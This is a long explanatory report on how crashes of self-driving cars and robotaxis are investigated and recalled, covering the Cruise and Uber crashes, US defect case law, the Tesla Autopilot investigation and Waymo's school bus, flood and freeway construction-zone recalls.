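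The robotaxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, although nothing required it to hurry. If it had waited briefly, Cruise's remote staff could have supplied the missing information, because they had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging.

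The car should therefore have acted sooner before the impact, even on poorer information, and then, within a few seconds, waited for better information after it. This supports Cooper and Levy's view that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation.

Stopping can be dangerous, however. In June 2022 another Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both vehicles. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former NHTSA safety adviser, calls stopping there the worst possible decision.

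### Telling a bug from a trade-off

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi. The software did what its designers had built it to do, so in this narrow sense there was no bug, but Cruise may not have weighed the risk of dragging someone against the benefit of clearing the road. A harmful behaviour can be a bug, which the designers did not intend; a trade-off, in which they accepted one risk to reduce another; or a gap in the design, where nobody considered the situation. An investigator can use several kinds of evidence to tell these apart.

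One kind of evidence is what the company wrote down before the crash. Uber could explain why it had introduced the one-second pause. A company that made such a choice carefully should also have figures for how many false alarms the pause prevented and how many real emergencies it would make worse. The NTSB's reports give no comparable reason for discarding the woman's earlier positions. If a company can't produce a record of a choice, it probably didn't make one.

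Another method is to replay the crash without a deadline. Investigators can freeze the recorded scene and let the software take as long as it needs. If it then reaches the right answer, it was short of time on the road; otherwise, the speed-accuracy trade-off did not cause the error. The software in the robotaxi that ran into the articulated bus would probably still be wrong because, according to IEEE Spectrum, it rejected correct lidar data in favour of a guess based on the size of an ordinary bus.

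Investigators can also change the suspected setting and measure how soon the car reacts and how often it brakes needlessly. If it reacts sooner but brakes needlessly more often, the supposed trade-off is real. If it reacts sooner with no more false alarms, the original setting made the car less safe without any benefit. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. This is weak evidence that the pause had been unnecessary, because Uber also changed other parts of the software and was by then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

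Manufacturers have a reason to blame the trade-off, as Cooper and Levy fear they will. A bug suggests careless engineering and a fault in every car that runs the software, whereas a trade-off sounds like a hard choice that any competitor would face. But a company that knowingly accepted a danger to pedestrians may prefer to call the danger a bug and say it has fixed it.

A deliberate trade-off can still be unreasonable if the safeguard it relies on is weak. Uber's pause made some sense if an alert operator was always ready to brake. But the company had removed the second operator about five months before the crash, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed video of the operator driving that night.

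### What a simulated rerun can prove

In a counterfactual simulation, investigators rerun a crash with something changed and see whether it still happens. Uber fed the sensor data from the Tempe crash into software from September 2018, six months later. According to Uber, the newer version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and begun braking more than four seconds before that impact.

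The rerun is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash, since the newer software used the same data. It does not show which software change was responsible for the different result, because Uber had made several. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. To isolate a cause, investigators would restore the old software and change one feature at a time, starting with the loss of tracking history.

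Recorded data also become less useful once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one. If it brakes, its cameras would have filmed the road from a different position, so engineers have to generate those images. They also have to guess how other people would have reacted. A rerun is therefore stronger evidence about what the software would have recognised than about how the encounter would have ended.

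Volvo dealt with some of this uncertainty by simulating 20 versions of the woman's movements, with different walking speeds and angles. With its factory-fitted automatic braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them, usually because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This does not mean the braking had an 85% chance of saving her, because the 20 versions may not be equally likely and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British research centre Thatcham tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Together, the simulations and track tests are strong evidence that switching off the factory braking mattered.

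Even a perfect simulation could not narrow the Tempe crash down to one cause, because an attentive operator, a working factory braking system or software that remembered the woman's path would each probably have prevented it. A simulation can show that correcting one failure would have been enough to prevent the crash, but not that the other failures were harmless.

A rerun of one crash also cannot show that a new version is safer overall. Software that stopped for every unclear object would avoid the woman in Tempe, but it would stop too often to be usable in ordinary traffic. Investigators should therefore also run the new version on a large sample of uneventful drives and count its needless stops. Cruise told NHTSA that its updated software would have kept the car still after the San Francisco impact. A regulator would also want to see what the software did with the pedestrian in other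 positions around and under the car.

### Probable cause and NHTSA's narrower question

The NTSB investigates why a crash happened and how to prevent similar ones. It found that the probable cause in Tempe was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and operator supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

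The NTSB's decision to name the operator's failure as the main cause is open to question. In the same report, the agency wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation and that Uber had not guarded against this. Since any one of several corrections would have prevented the crash, choosing one failure as the main cause is a matter of judgement. The agency's recommendations better reflect the wider problem, because they were addressed to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber.

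NHTSA investigates whether a group of vehicles has a safety-related defect. Two weeks after the San Francisco crash, it opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. Three weeks later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it might make them pull over after a collision when they should stay still. NHTSA also analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise about how its cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with a pedestrian. Three of the collisions caused injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

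Answering the narrower question can lead to a faster repair. Cruise recalled its software five weeks after the crash, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to publish its findings on Tempe. But NHTSA could close the case without explaining everything that had gone wrong. The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA wrote in its closing summary that the robotaxi "took avoiding action" in all five collisions, but did not discuss whether the one in San Francisco should have braked earlier. According to Koopman's timeline, it should have started slowing down almost three seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

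## Deciding whether incidents amount to a defect

Knowing why one car crashed does not show whether the whole fleet is defective. Suppose a robotaxi brakes late for a cyclist because its software took half a second too long to recognise the bicycle. The cause may have been a rare combination of glare and an unusual bicycle, or every car in the fleet may do the same thing at dusk. To order a recall, NHTSA has to show that the problem affects the vehicles as a group and that the risk is unreasonable. Courts interpreted these requirements in the 1970s and 1980s, in cases about wheels, steering parts and brakes.

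### From screening to court

| Step | What happens | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff read complaints, crash reports and manufacturers' data | No action, or a formal investigation |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA sends the manufacturer an information request and studies the answers | Closure, recall or upgrade |
| Engineering analysis | Engineers test vehicles, study crashes in detail and may compare rival models | Closure, recall or a recall request |
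| Recall request | NHTSA asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles | Recall or refusal |
| Initial decision | NHTSA announces that it has found a defect and releases its evidence | Recall or a public meeting |
| Public meeting | The manufacturer and anyone else interested can argue against the finding or for it | Closure or a final decision |
| Final decision | NHTSA orders a recall | Recall or refusal |
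| Court | The government sues to enforce the order | A judge decides whether there is a defect |

*Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that NHTSA received 75,267 complaints in 2019 and judged that 32,482 needed a closer look. *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, also from the agency, explains that no fixed number of reports triggers an investigation. Staff score each possible defect by its frequency, severity and how easily someone would detect it, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*.

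Severity can count for far more than frequency. In April 2026 NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that brings a parked car to its owner with nobody at the wheel. TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe* lists 159 incidents and no reported injuries. Electrek reported that NHTSA stressed it had not found the feature free of defects. But NHTSA had recently upgraded another Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis on the basis of nine crashes, one of them fatal. In that case the Full Self-Driving system had failed to warn drivers when glare or fog blinded its cameras.

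NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in four months and an engineering analysis in twelve, but it often takes much longer. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the Transportation Department's inspector general examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and the engineering analyses for 1,001. Preliminary evaluations from 2021 averaged 296 days, but half of the investigations in that small sample were still open, so the final figure was probably higher. A company that updates its driving software every six weeks would release 14 versions in 617 days, so NHTSA could be investigating a version that is no longer in use.

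Manufacturers file nearly all recalls before NHTSA orders anything. The agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but opened only 88 formal investigations, partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions. A company that waits risks a fine and months of bad publicity. NHTSA also has good reason to settle, because if a manufacturer defies an order, the court hears all the evidence afresh and the government has to prove the defect. In the X-Cars case, the government sued in 1983, the trial took 113 days in court, and the appeal ended in 1988.

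These incentives get many cars repaired quickly, but they mean judges rarely decide what counts as a defect. The leading cases all predate driving software.

### Three General Motors cases

The main definition of a defect comes from a federal appeals court decision, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*. The case concerned wheels that had broken on pickup trucks, some of which owners had overloaded with campers. General Motors argued that a wheel is not defective if it breaks only when owners ignore the load limits. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever the cause.

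The court rejected both arguments. It held that a vehicle is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes any abuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. General Motors' lawyer had said everybody knew owners sometimes overloaded their trucks. The government does not have to explain why a part fails. But failures from ordinary wear do not count, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving abuse it could not have foreseen, such as a load four times the limit.

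The court interpreted "significant" to mean little more than "not trivial". The government had statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, and its statistician projected 1,503 failures among all the owners who had contacted the agency. The court considered that number, about one in 540 of the wheels General Motors had fitted, clearly significant. But it sent the case back for trial because some of the trucks had been carrying very heavy loads.

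The second case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), concerned the pitman arm, a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. If it broke, the driver could no longer steer. General Motors accepted that the part was defective but argued that it broke only in slow manoeuvres such as parking. Its expert predicted two injuries among the about 40,000 cars still in use, and less than a 1% chance of a death. The court still found the risk unreasonable. The company had sold six times as many replacement arms as for neighbouring model years, some arms had broken while people were driving, and each break caused a loss of control.

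The majority explained this in only a paragraph. Judge Leventhal's partial dissent, much of which the majority accepted, is more useful for software. Leventhal wanted judges to use common sense in weighing safety against cost. Any factory produces an occasional bad car, and preventing every one would make cars unaffordable. But if a systematic fault in a whole class of cars disables a vital part, Leventhal would presume the risk is unreasonable unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

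The government lost the third case, X-Cars. Drivers complained that the rear wheels of General Motors' 1980 X-cars locked too early under braking, which could send the car into a spin. NHTSA said it had more than 4,000 such complaints. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that the complaints did not prove a defect. A broken wheel is obviously a failure, but any car can skid because of ice, worn tyres or a driver who brakes too hard. The government therefore had to show that the X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have.

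Tests of 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars found nothing unusual about the X-car's brakes, and nobody could reproduce the skids that drivers described. Publicity had also distorted the number of complaints. After NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning, more reports arrived in two weeks than in the previous three and a half years.

General Motors also showed that X-cars had fewer accidents than various rival models. The government replied that a rare brake fault would not show up in overall accident figures, because driver error causes most crashes. The same problem arises when a robotaxi company answers a complaint about one kind of mistake with its overall crash rate.

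### Applying the cases to software

In a bulletin on automated technologies, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply these cases. It treats software, including updates, as vehicle equipment, so a dangerous fault in a program can require a recall. When the agency knows the cause of a hazard, it considers the software defective even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For this it relies on another General Motors case, about carburettors that could start engine fires, in which the court thought even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many.

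NHTSA also applied the idea of foreseeable abuse to drivers who stop paying attention. A system that lets the driver give up control may be defective if it does not account for a distracted driver having to take over. A manufacturer that fails to provide secure updates may also have to recall its vehicles if the failure creates a safety risk.

The bulletin is not binding. In it, NHTSA quotes the passage about systematic faults from the pitman arm case without mentioning that it comes from Leventhal's partial dissent, which carries less authority than the majority opinion.

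These cases are harder to apply to learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules that engineers wrote. No part breaks, and no two failures look quite the same. If a robotaxi brakes late for a cyclist, the cyclist may have swerved or the road may have been wet, so the incident is more like an X-car skidding than a wheel breaking. The company could argue, as General Motors did, that the circumstances were to blame.

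NHTSA should still have better evidence than it had in X-Cars. There it had to rely on drivers' memories of a skid, whereas a robotaxi records what its sensors detected and when it braked. If investigators replay the scene and the software brakes late every time, they have the kind of engineering evidence that was missing in 1988. The fault is then very likely to be in every car that runs the same program.

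### What the failures have in common

NHTSA also has to decide how to group incidents. It could do so by scenario (the car meets a stopped school bus), by behaviour (the car fails to stay stopped) or by software version. The same record can look excellent or alarming depending on the grouping, as a table with invented figures shows.

| Group | Failures | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 24 | 50 million miles | One every 2.1 million miles |
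| All stopped school buses | 24 | 40,000 buses | 1 in 1,667 |
| Stopped buses approached from a side street | 16 | 2,000 buses | 1 in 125 |
| Side-street approaches with the latest software | 1 | 500 buses | 1 in 500 |

Few parents would accept a car that drives past one in 125 of the buses it approaches from a side street, even if it fails only once every 2.1 million miles. The last row suggests that an update helped. Earlier versions failed 15 times in 1,500 side-street approaches, so without any improvement we would expect five failures in 500. The chance of seeing one or none would be only about 4%.

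A manufacturer can also group incidents too narrowly, describing each failure in so much detail that no two are alike and then calling every one an edge case, a rare situation that nobody could have planned for.

NHTSA faced this choice after a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The robotaxi came from a side street and stopped, but then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered more than approaches from side streets. The agency asked about any case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading or unloading, was about to start or just finishing, or had its stop arm out. It also asked for the software version in each incident, the company's explanation of the failure and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered.

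This seems the right way to define a defect in learned software. The behaviour and the scenario describe what the car must not do, in terms a parent or a judge can understand. The software version shows which cars have the fault and when it began, and the number of buses lets NHTSA calculate a rate.

### When one incident is enough

NHTSA opened the school bus investigation because of a single media report, although nobody had crashed. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

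One incident is very weak evidence of how often a failure happens, but it can be good evidence of the cause. If this were the only incident in 100 million miles, the true rate could be anything from one in 18 million miles to one in 4 billion, at 95% confidence. But the robotaxi had stopped for the bus and then driven around it, which suggests a decision that the software might repeat at other buses. Waymo has since recalled the software.

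A single incident is enough to open an investigation if the result is serious or the behaviour looks repeatable. It can also establish a defect if engineers find the cause and show that it will recur, because under the 2016 bulletin NHTSA then does not need a record of failures. If a replay gives a different result each time, or the cause remains unknown, the agency needs more incidents or many simulated tests.

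The case of the Waymo robotaxi that struck a child in Santa Monica is harder to judge. The child had minor injuries, and the robotaxi may have reacted as quickly as anyone could expect. NHTSA is asking whether it showed "appropriate caution" beforehand. The car was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency also planned to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact.

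Caution matters more than reaction time here, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.4 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. At 15 mph, the car stops after 5.9 metres. At 25 mph, it hits the child at about 19 mph, even though it reacts just as fast and may still be within the speed limit.

No federal standard specifies how slowly a car should pass a row of double-parked vehicles outside a school. If NHTSA went to court, it would have to show, as in X-Cars, that the vehicle was at fault and not just the circumstances. Its best argument would be that these circumstances recur every school day, so software that does not slow down for them has a systematic fault. NHTSA could prove this much more easily with records of how the fleet drives past other schools than with the one crash.

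### The Tesla Autopilot investigation

The largest test of these ideas so far was NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system. NHTSA opened the investigation after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. The analysis took almost two years, although Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA decides most such cases within a year.

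NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
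| Full Self-Driving Beta, a separate Tesla system, was involved | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully in use, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its finding on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. For 109 of the frontal crashes, it could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. At 60 mph, a driver who sees a stationary vehicle five seconds ahead can wait about three seconds before braking and still stop in time. But in 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could assess braking, the driver had braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

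These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so the requirements were evidently too weak. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. When a driver turned the wheel slightly, those systems paused their steering and then resumed, whereas Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. It concluded that Tesla had combined a system that did much of the driving with weak checks on the driver, and that this had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

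The reasoning follows Wheels closely, with inattentive drivers in place of overloaded trucks, and it doesn't require any part of the car to have broken. NHTSA also avoided the main weakness of its X-Cars case because it had video and data logs as well as complaints, and a comparison with competitors' cars supported its explanation.

The investigation did not establish that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA chose not to rely on simple crash rates. Tesla was automatically notified mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Autopilot may also have prevented crashes that therefore never entered the data, but that would not make its checks on drivers adequate, and stronger checks would not remove whatever benefits the system has.

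Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA discussed its findings with the company. NHTSA had not yet made an initial decision, so no court considered whether weak supervision of drivers counts as a defect.

### Average safety and specific hazards

Robotaxi companies can cite a strong overall record, such as the 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes that Waymo reported. NHTSA estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars in October 2025 and 3,067 in January 2026. If the fleet had kept driving two million miles a week, it would have driven about 245 million miles by December 2026.

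At the national rate, human drivers would have about 190 reported injuries over that distance, which is enough for a good comparison. Deaths are still difficult to compare because human drivers would have fewer than three. The national rates also include motorways and country roads, where robotaxis have done less of their driving.

Koopman and Widen argue that average safety is not enough. They ask readers to imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject it because pedestrians would bear a new risk for other people's benefit. Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of limits that a car has to meet, including one on average risk.

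According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall risk when deciding whether there is a defect. They point to a driver assistance system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. They argue that most people would object to a company programming its cars to break the law, even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

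However, recalls can lead to deaths if they slow down a safer technology. Suppose robotaxis cause 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, and a fleet of them drives two million miles a week. If a recall takes the fleet off the road and people make the same trips in ordinary cars, about 1.2 more people will be injured each week, or five in a month. Keeping the fleet off the road for a month to repair a fault that injures one person a year would do more harm than good.

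But this argument concerns how to carry out a recall, not whether a defect exists. The company can usually repair software while the cars keep running, or keep the cars away from schools at certain hours until the update is ready. A low average risk is a good reason to choose a mild temporary restriction, but not to leave a known fault in place when an update could remove it.

The decision about whether a defect exists should take overall risk into account when the repair itself is dangerous. In X-Cars, the trial judge noted that the apparent fix for rear wheels that locked too early was to make the front wheels lock sooner, which would lengthen stopping distances. A robotaxi company might similarly show that it could prevent one more late stop a year only by causing hundreds of needless stops. If the needless stops would injure more people, the remaining risk of late stops may be reasonable.

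### Agreeing a tolerance in advance

Much of the difficulty in X-Cars came from the word "premature". The government had no measure of when a wheel ought to lock, so its claim depended on what drivers expected. The phrase "braked too late" will cause the same difficulty unless someone has decided beforehand how late is too late and how often that may happen. The tolerance for risk that Cooper and colleagues want regulators to set would help with this.

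Suppose a company and NHTSA have agreed that when a pedestrian or cyclist enters a car's path, the car may take more than 0.9 seconds to brake in at most one case in 1,000. If the fleet meets 5,000 such cases a year, that allows about five late reactions. A single late reaction, with no sign of a common cause, could reasonably count as an edge case. But a fleet that only just met the tolerance would have about a 0.5% chance of 12 or more late reactions in a year, so 12 would be strong evidence that the cars were worse than the company had promised.

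The total could still hide a specific hazard. Suppose there are only five late reactions, but all of them involve cyclists at dusk, who make up 500 of the 5,000 cases. At the tolerated rate, that group would average half a late reaction, and the chance of five or more would be about one in 6,000. An investigator who checks 240 combinations of conditions will sometimes find a striking cluster by chance, but would find one this unlikely only about 4% of the time. Testing the software on new simulated cyclists at dusk would show within days whether the hazard is real.

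The tolerance therefore has to apply to each important condition as well as to the average, which puts Koopman and Widen's argument into practice. It should also depend on severity. A regulator might tolerate a few reactions that are a tenth of a second late, but none so late that the car would hit someone at 25 mph.

Some behaviour should have no such allowance. If engineers find that the software drives around stopped school buses because nobody designed it to wait, the company can correct the fault, and it makes little sense to ask whether the car has exceeded its allowance. An allowance suits errors that remain after reasonable effort, such as occasional misreadings of a poor image. It also can't cover hazards that nobody thought to list, so NHTSA would still have to judge the cause and severity of each incident involving them.

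Meeting the tolerance would not rule out a defect under current law, because a court can still find one if the failures are significant and the risk is unreasonable. A company might claim otherwise, or treat the tolerance as permission to stop improving. NHTSA would also need fleet records to count late reactions and the situations in which one could have occurred. With those records, it could act on a pattern of late braking before a late stop killed a cyclist.

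## Recalling software and checking that the repair worked

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. On Friday, April 24, 2026, for example, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall software that had let a robotaxi drive into floodwater. The company reported the defect on May 1, the last day allowed, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

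The report must identify the vehicles, describe the defect and its danger, list the events that led to the decision and set out the remedy. The manufacturer must then write to owners, normally within 60 days, and repair the vehicles for free. It must send NHTSA a draft of the letter at least five days before mailing it. After that, it must file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones.

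A manufacturer that breaks these rules faces the same maximum fines as one that breaks the crash-reporting order. Each vehicle can count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $27,874, so breaking the rules for 3,000 robotaxis could cost up to about $84 million.

Because the five days run from a decision, a company might try to gain time by putting off the decision. Federal courts have partly closed this gap by holding that the duty begins when the manufacturer should have recognised the defect, but that date is easy to dispute. In an earlier case, Waymo's cars had hit chains and gates across roads. The company finished updating its fleet on December 26, 2024, but did not decide on a recall until May 1, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. It spent part of the time in between discussing with NHTSA how to compare the risks of automated cars.

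### When the manufacturer owns the fleet

Congress wrote these duties for cars owned by millions of private individuals, many of whom never bring a recalled car in for repair. The progress reports therefore focus on how many vehicles the manufacturer has repaired.

A robotaxi company can update every car itself, so it may have repaired the whole fleet before it files the recall. Several of the usual recall duties then achieve little. Waymo sends no letters to owners because it is the only owner, and nobody has to tell its passengers or the school districts where it operates. Its progress reports could list 100% completion for five years without showing whether the repair works. NHTSA would learn more by asking how many failures have happened since the update and in how many situations one could have happened.

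Even when the repair is a remote software update, the legal recall process makes the manufacturer describe the fault in public and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to judge. Without it, a company could change its software without disclosing what had been wrong. Some manufacturers object to calling a remote update a recall, a word that suggests a trip to the dealer. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the word outdated.

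The public descriptions could be better. Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, although it explained the school bus fault in detail under another heading.

### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a robotaxi drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo explained the behaviour in its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour before the release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the software could classify a robotaxi stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and start the car moving again to clear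 the way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| September 22 | First known failure |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
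| January 23, 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

Waymo finished the repair eight weeks after the first known failure. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer might not have written to owners by then. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault, the last on November 14, but no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented a higher total of 19 incidents by November 24, when NHTSA official Topka emailed Waymo about them (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Topka also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo would not suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the Austin total had reached 23, and a district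 spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

The NTSB describes one of these later incidents in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, an empty robotaxi in Austin met an oncoming school bus, which had stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The robotaxi stopped and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus.

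In its recall report, Waymo said its software made the cars pass school buses to clear the way, but that cause is not part of this account. The update may have removed it completely and still left the cars passing school buses for another reason. A child stepping off the bus is in the same danger whatever the cause, so a recall that defines the defect only by its cause is too narrow.

### What the recall query can establish

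A recall query is an NHTSA investigation into whether a completed recall was adequate. RQ26006 covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will use it to assess the remedy and find what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA could then demand a new or wider recall.

In the opening document, NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential in that document.

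Even if a majority of the incidents came after the update, the weekly rate could have fallen, because the period after the update may be much longer than the period before it. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, with 40 in the nine weeks before Waymo finished the update and 60 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7, and the rate per car would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. The update would then have helped a good deal, though few people would call a repair adequate if the cars passed another 60 stopped buses.

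Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

Neither a comparison with human drivers nor a low average crash rate justifies leaving a fault that an update could remove. Human drivers also pass school buses, including five who passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall.

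### Restricting where the cars drive

A company can often keep its cars away from a hazard long before it can make them able to handle it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles after this one incident and told NHTSA that it was still working on a final remedy.

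These restrictions narrow the operational design domain. They take effect quickly and are easier to check than new driving behaviour. If a company bans its cars from freeways, a regulator can confirm compliance from location records alone. A flood restriction is less certain because it depends on predicting where water will collect.

Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. In April 2026, six Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures. On May 18, seven more robotaxis drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

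This time the remedy included new software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the update by June 29.

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Eight incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides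 in its other markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo filed another recall that month, 26E086, for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The interim remedy was again a ban on freeway driving. On the same day, it filed a separate recall of the fleet for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already repaired that fault.

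The 11 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but they are strong evidence that the June remedy was inadequate, because the same dangerous behaviour returned about three months after every car had the update. They do not show whether the original fault survived or a different one had the same result. The June report does not help much with that question, because it gives the cause as wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone, without dividing the 13 spring incidents between the two.

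California could end the freeway driving at once because Waymo needs the state's permit. If Waymo had refused to stop elsewhere, NHTSA's procedure for ordering a recall would have taken much longer.

Waymo was much more willing to suspend service on freeways and flooded roads than at the times when children travel to and from school. Restricting service for four hours each school day would affect about 12% of the week, and Waymo could have limited the restriction to streets with bus stops. After violations continued in Austin, this would have been a reasonable precaution until Waymo had shown that the repair worked.

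### Tesla's repair depended on drivers

Tesla also repaired its cars remotely in the Autopilot recall, 23V838, but the repair had to change what drivers did. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. The update made its warnings more prominent, added checks on when drivers could use the automatic steering, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

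NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 in April 2024, about four months after Tesla filed the recall. The agency had received reports of crashes in updated cars and done preliminary tests, and it soon counted 20 such crashes. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A car could therefore count as repaired while its driver used the old settings. Tesla had also released updates for related problems outside the recall, which made it harder to say what the remedy was. The query was still open in autumn 2025.

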